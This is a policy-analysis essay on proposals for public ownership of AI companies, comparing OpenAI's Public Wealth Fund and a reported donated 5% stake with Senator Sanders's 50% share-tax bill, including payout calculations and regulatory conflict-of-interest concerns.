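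Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, supplied some evidence for this. Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Calvin hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". But that dispute was about safety rules, so it doesn't show that OpenAI opposes a wealth fund. Calvin also thought the paper was a real improvement on earlier, vaguer ones, and he liked its ideas on auditing and incident reports.

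Leicht is clearly right about the political work. Altman told Axios that a "senior Republican" had agreed that capital was gaining too much leverage over labour. But Angelo points out that the president and the Republican Congress showed little appetite for regulating AI. It is harder to know whether OpenAI meant the paper as cover. The paper has at least been useful to people who want to go further than OpenAI. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his Senate office, Senator Bernie Sanders cites the fund as an endorsement of the idea behind his own bill.

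Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She thought the company's proposals would leave it with a lot of freedom, under limits it had largely helped to define. She didn't think this was a reason to dismiss the paper, and she agreed that governments are behind. The fund illustrates her point about limits, since AI companies would help decide how much they pay.

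Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard most of the ideas at the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024, and that a way to carry them out was missing. In Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, Eryk Salvaggio calls OpenAI's paper marketing copy presented as policy. His example is the section on helping workers start AI-powered businesses, which states no role for the government and would bring OpenAI customers. The fund is a weaker example because OpenAI can't use it as a sales pitch.

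Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the tech industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance or try a basic income. OpenAI's paper proposes stronger unemployment benefits and emergency cash alongside the fund. Tying payments to the industry could also help if AI takes many jobs, because AI companies would probably be very profitable and the fund would pay most when people needed it most. In an ordinary recession, though, people would lose jobs and dividends at the same time.

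*Welcome to the Machine*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, calls the plan statist. It argues that little real capitalism survives in big business once the federal government gets involved, and cites broadband subsidies and the government's stake in Intel. A fund that owned small stakes in thousands of companies and didn't vote its shares would avoid much of this problem, but OpenAI proposes neither limit.

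Gardels, who edits Noema, supports the proposal. He is wary of OpenAI's self-interest but thinks the paper is more ambitious than anything politicians have offered. He argues that as machines produce more of the value, wealth will go to those who "own the robots", and the richest 10% of Americans already own 93% of equities. This is a good argument for wider ownership, but he would fund it with a 2.5% share levy that is in Altman's essay and not in the OpenAI paper. He also imagines universal investment accounts, which the paper doesn't propose.

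### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and "a starting point for discussion", much as Altman had described his essay. The company invited comments by email, planned discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and offered research grants. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox.

OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, published on 17 August 2026, announced grants to 14 projects. They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI wrote that technology companies should not make these choices alone, which partly answers Velasco, though OpenAI chose the recipients.

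Few of the projects deal with the fund. In the closest one, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership, pension-based ownership and other models. The Centre for European Policy Studies will study who gains from AI in Europe. Other grants went to work on hospital records in Brazil and parliamentary oversight in South Korea. The projects last six months, and results are due in 2027.

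The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, will examine how AI changes the balance between taxes on wages, profits and capital gains. It will judge the options by standards including neutrality, simplicity and economic efficiency. A neutral tax treats similar activities alike, so a special tax on automated labour would do poorly on that standard. The grant could therefore lead to a case against such a tax, which OpenAI itself suggested.

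In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government shares, a possible way to seed a fund.

OpenAI's own emphasis was by then moving back towards access to AI. *The Participation Economy* (2026), written for G20 ministers and dated 2 September, describes the April ideas as "exploratory options" that people might refine, combine or reject. It doesn't mention the Public Wealth Fund. Its sample national strategy includes energy, data centres, training and affordable AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks for a user). People would gain mainly by using agents to do better work or start businesses. That could help a nurse with an idea for a new tool, but it would do little for someone too ill to work, whereas a wealth fund would still pay that person a dividend.

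## A donated 5% stake or a compulsory 50% tax

Altman was trying to interest the US government in owning part of OpenAI well before the company published its April paper. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that he privately approached officials in early 2025. With a donated stake, AI companies would give a small part of their shares to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, instead wants a compulsory 50% tax, also paid in shares.

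### The talks and their outcome

Sanders first spoke about his plan in the Senate on 1 June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. The transcript on GovInfo, the government's document site, shows that he promised to introduce a bill "in the coming weeks". Fortune (2026) describes him as presenting a bill on 2 June, but he only announced it that day. The official record of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) shows that it was introduced on 18 June.

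Altman asked to see Sanders in the week of the speech, and they talked for nearly an hour. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) cites people with knowledge of the conversation who said Altman also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but couldn't support 50%. On the record, Altman said only that the meeting was "great" and that the two "obviously don't agree on everything". Sanders's spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points, including the 50% figure.

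On 5 June President Trump told reporters that a public stake would be almost "a partnership with the American public", and that AI executives would probably visit the White House the following week to discuss it. Later that month Semafor reported that no such meeting had yet materialised. Its unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed about where the shares should go. Bessent favoured Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

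The 5% figure also comes from unnamed sources. Quartz (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 2 July that Altman and his colleagues had sketched a plan for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to each contribute 5%. A person familiar with the matter described the conversations as very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), although the headline of The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) suggests a firm offer. OpenAI and the White House did not respond to requests for comment from several news organisations.

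The other companies may well decline to join. In June a person close to Anthropic said the company was not talking to the administration about providing equity, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, so its board would have to explain to outside shareholders why it should give away a 5% stake.

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the administration appears to have announced an agreement. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares either, although it confidentially filed draft papers for a listing in June. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in a September interview, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of public concern about AI safety. Difficulty raising money may be another reason for the delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI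 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has had to lower its fundraising targets because investors showed less interest than it expected.

Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. In mid-August, BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, listed one sponsor and no action since 18 June, when the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

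### How the 50% tax would work

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each AI company would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000, and an existing 10% stake would shrink to 5%. Altman's levy would take about 28 years to dilute owners that much.

The text also taxes later share issues, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. Whenever a company sold shares to investors or gave them to staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. That would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. If a company sold $20 billion of new shares, it would have to give the fund another $20 billion worth. The fund would already own half the company and so bear half of that cost, but the private owners would bear the other $10 billion (own calculation). A profitable chipmaker could mostly avoid this by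 not issuing shares. OpenAI would find that harder and would have a strong reason to borrow instead, since it could spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, according to a report cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Four kinds of business count:

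- running AI data centres
- making chips and other computing equipment for AI
- developing, distributing or selling AI models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train
- researching or making advanced robots

Both OpenAI and Nvidia would therefore owe the tax. Any machine that uses AI to do commercial work partly without human control counts as an advanced robot, so a tractor maker that sells self-driving models could owe it too.

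Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days, and only that part would owe the tax. After the split, the AI company couldn't own, lend to, share directors with or be owned by a non-AI business. Read literally, this rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its search engine from the AI models and data centres that search now depends on. Large companies usually need a year or more to split, so the deadline looks unrealistic.

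A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including founders' shares with extra votes. Altman's 2021 plan didn't address shares of that kind. With half the votes, the Commission could block any proposal that needed a majority. It would also usually win contested votes, because some other shareholders wouldn't vote.

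The returns could go to direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office says a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend that 5%. To pay it out, Congress would still have to pass either a law each year or a standing law.

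It's also unclear where the cash would come from. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the other shareholders would receive the same amount as the fund. OpenAI is in no position to contribute, since Radar Digital relays a report that it made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Commission could choose to sell shares instead, but that would shrink the public's half.

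### Money with or without votes

Sanders argues in the bill's findings that AI gets its value from books, code, journalism and conversations that people produced over generations, so the public should share in the wealth. This is a reasonable argument for paying people, but it doesn't show that the government should help run the companies. Alaskans, for example, receive a dividend from oil without voting on how oil companies operate.

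The case for votes depends on harms that a dividend can't compensate for. An extra $1,000 a year does little for someone who loses a $50,000 job to AI, and a shareholder without votes has to accept whatever the managers decide. Sanders's office wants the Commission to use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". His team told Cappelletti and Kim that the public needed 50% to have decision-making power.

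Congress could regulate the companies without owning them. A safety law can cover every developer, including those too small to owe the tax, and a company can challenge a regulator in court. A director, however, hears about a plan before the company carries it out and can object even if no law forbids it. Public directors could therefore supplement regulation but would be a poor replacement for it.

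The bill gives the fund's directors unusual freedom to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this costs the company money, and nobody could sue them for it. These goals can conflict. Robots might make a warehouse safer but put its staff out of work, and the bill doesn't give either safety or jobs priority.

Altman doesn't seem to have explained in public why he couldn't support 50%. The cost to OpenAI's owners is an obvious reason. At the June valuation of about $850 billion, half the company was worth about $425 billion. OpenAI is also raising money, and it would have to tell investors that a government commission would hold half the votes, whereas a 5% gift would leave the present managers in charge.

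Nolan suggests that a gift made before a listing would cost OpenAI relatively little and win a lot of political goodwill. The gift would be 5% of the company whenever OpenAI made it, so waiting wouldn't cost it a larger share. But goodwill could be especially useful before a listing, when new investors are worrying about what the government might do.

### What each person would get

The calculations below again assume 250 million adults and a yearly payout of 4%. OpenAI's latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, is the target for a funding round it hasn't completed. For AI companies as a group, the table uses $14 trillion, because Sanders estimates that a 50% stake in them is worth $7 trillion.

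| Stake | Value of stake | Per adult, once | Per adult, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $850bn | $42.5bn | $170 | $6.80 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25tn | $62.5bn | $250 | $10 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $1.25tn | $625bn | $2,500 | $100 |
| 5% of all AI companies | $700bn | $2,800 | $112 |
| 50% of all AI companies | $7tn | $28,000 | $1,120 |

An adult could receive the one-off amount or the yearly payments, but not both, because the fund has to keep the shares to keep earning a return. The 5% figure for all companies also overstates what Altman's plan would raise. Sanders's bill covers chipmakers and data centres, so his total presumably includes companies like Nvidia, while the plan reported in July named only a few AI developers.

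Even the largest yearly payment in the table is about a twelfth of the $13,500 that Altman forecast in 2021. The donated stake would pay so little because it is small and given only once. Paying every adult $1,000 a year from 5% stakes would require the companies to be worth $125 trillion, far more than all US listed companies combined.

These amounts are also small beside the federal budget. The government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the $1.7 billion return on 5% of OpenAI at the June valuation would cover about two hours of spending. The stake would grow with the company, but even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, each adult would get only $68 a year. Sanders's $350 billion would be about 5% of federal spending, enough to pay for a substantial programme if the companies could produce the cash.

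### Owning what the government regulates

The administration has begun reviewing powerful models for national security risks before release. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would gain financially from letting the company release new models. Tom's Hardware pointed out that news of the 5% talks came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The timing doesn't show that either affected the other, but any later decision in OpenAI's favour would look suspicious if the government owned shares.

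Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and argues that such a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow.

The government already has a financial interest in companies' success, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a company paid the full rate, a 5% stake would raise the government's claim on each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents, giving the government a much stronger reason to treat the company leniently. Unlike a general profits tax, ownership also gives the government a reason to favour particular firms. The government taxes OpenAI's competitors too, but if it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would gain when OpenAI took their customers. Equal stakes in the leading companies would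 reduce that bias, though new competitors would still be at a disadvantage. The fund could reduce it further by selling most of its AI shares and buying a small stake in every large company, as OpenAI's April paper would allow.

Sanders would leave the shares with a commission separate from the safety regulators. That helps, but Congress oversees those regulators and would also spend the fund's returns. If voters came to rely on a yearly payment, a member of Congress who proposed slowing AI down would also be proposing to cut that payment.

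The public would also be exposed to a fall in AI shares. Sanders's office says that if the shares fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". He is right that taxpayers wouldn't lose money they had invested, because the fund would pay nothing for its shares. But if the fund lost half its value, the $1,000 payment would drop to about $500, and any health or housing programme that relied on the fund would need money from elsewhere. Such payments can fall sharply, as Alaska's dividend did from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 a year later, according to the bill's own findings.

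The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. Congress could still rescue one with other money, and it might feel more pressure to do so if every American had a stake in the company.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). One danger is that politicians could use the votes for their own purposes. For example, an administration that disliked how a chatbot answered questions about the president might press for changes through the company's board without passing a law.

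Sanders's proposal includes several safeguards against this. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly. His office also describes the lists of candidates as bipartisan, but under the text, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. If one party held both chambers, its leaders would choose every candidate, including those from outside the party. A donated 5% stake carries less risk because it couldn't control a company, and OpenAI could remove most of the remaining risk by donating non-voting shares.

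Critics quoted by The Center Square, a news service, expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. Sanders anticipated that companies might leave, so one that moved its headquarters abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the US and it did significant business there. But these rules apply to existing companies that move, and a new founder could start in London or Toronto. They would have good reason to if success in America meant giving up half the company.

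The president may not have the legal power to accept the donated stake. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told Nolan that the administration would probably need authorisation from Congress to hold the shares, unless it used a government-affiliated body. The administration acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but according to Tom's Hardware it did so by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, a law Congress had passed to support chipmaking. OpenAI's donation would involve no such grant. Sanders's bill would provide the authority by creating the fund in law, though companies would almost certainly challenge the tax in court.
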